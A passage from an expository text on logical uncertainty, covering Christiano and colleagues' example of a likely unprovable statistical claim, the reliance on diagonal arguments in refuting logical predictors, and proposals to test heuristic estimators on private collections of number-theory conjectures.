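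Theorists can complete diagonal arguments, an advantage that is unrelated to the importance of what the arguments show. Christiano and colleagues give a contrasting example of a claim that may have no proof. Let f be a complicated function whose values are 0 or 1, with no apparent pattern or bias, and consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. If the values were tosses of a fair coin, the claim would fail with a probability below 1 in 10^28. So the claim is almost certainly true, but a proof would need to use some special structure in f, and f may have none.

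They suspect that such ordinary unprovable statements are everywhere, but expect that nobody can prove that a typical one is unprovable. It is easy to prove in a stronger theory that Gödel's sentence is unprovable, so that sentence would remain the standard example even if it were very unusual. Complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem requires, is in a similar position. Researchers suspect that most functions are hard to compute, but diagonal arguments are practically the only way they have found to prove that particular functions are hard.

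If this is right, the published refutations of logical predictors are a biased sample of their flaws. A theorist who wants to show that *every* program fails at something has few tools besides diagonal arguments, and may come to focus on guarantees that a diagonal sentence can refute. The record partly supports this, since diagonal arguments produced theorems about computable coherence and Π₁ sentences, while the cases against the modified Demski prior and the Solomonoff-inspired predictor stayed incomplete. But researchers found the problems with those two predictors, and Christiano's example with the 90% statistic, by thinking about simple cases, so their use of diagonal arguments had not kept them from noticing other kinds of failure.

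There was also a practical reason to rely on proofs. The modified Demski prior and the logical induction algorithm are far too slow to test on a thousand ordinary questions, so proofs and thought experiments are nearly the only evidence about them.

Researchers can run estimators for circuits, so a calculation with three variables could expose a negative estimate for a square. For number theory, Christiano and colleagues sampled at random from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in the field, and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They proposed testing estimators on a large collection of such examples and keeping many of them private, because a designer who knows the questions can write the expected answers into the program.
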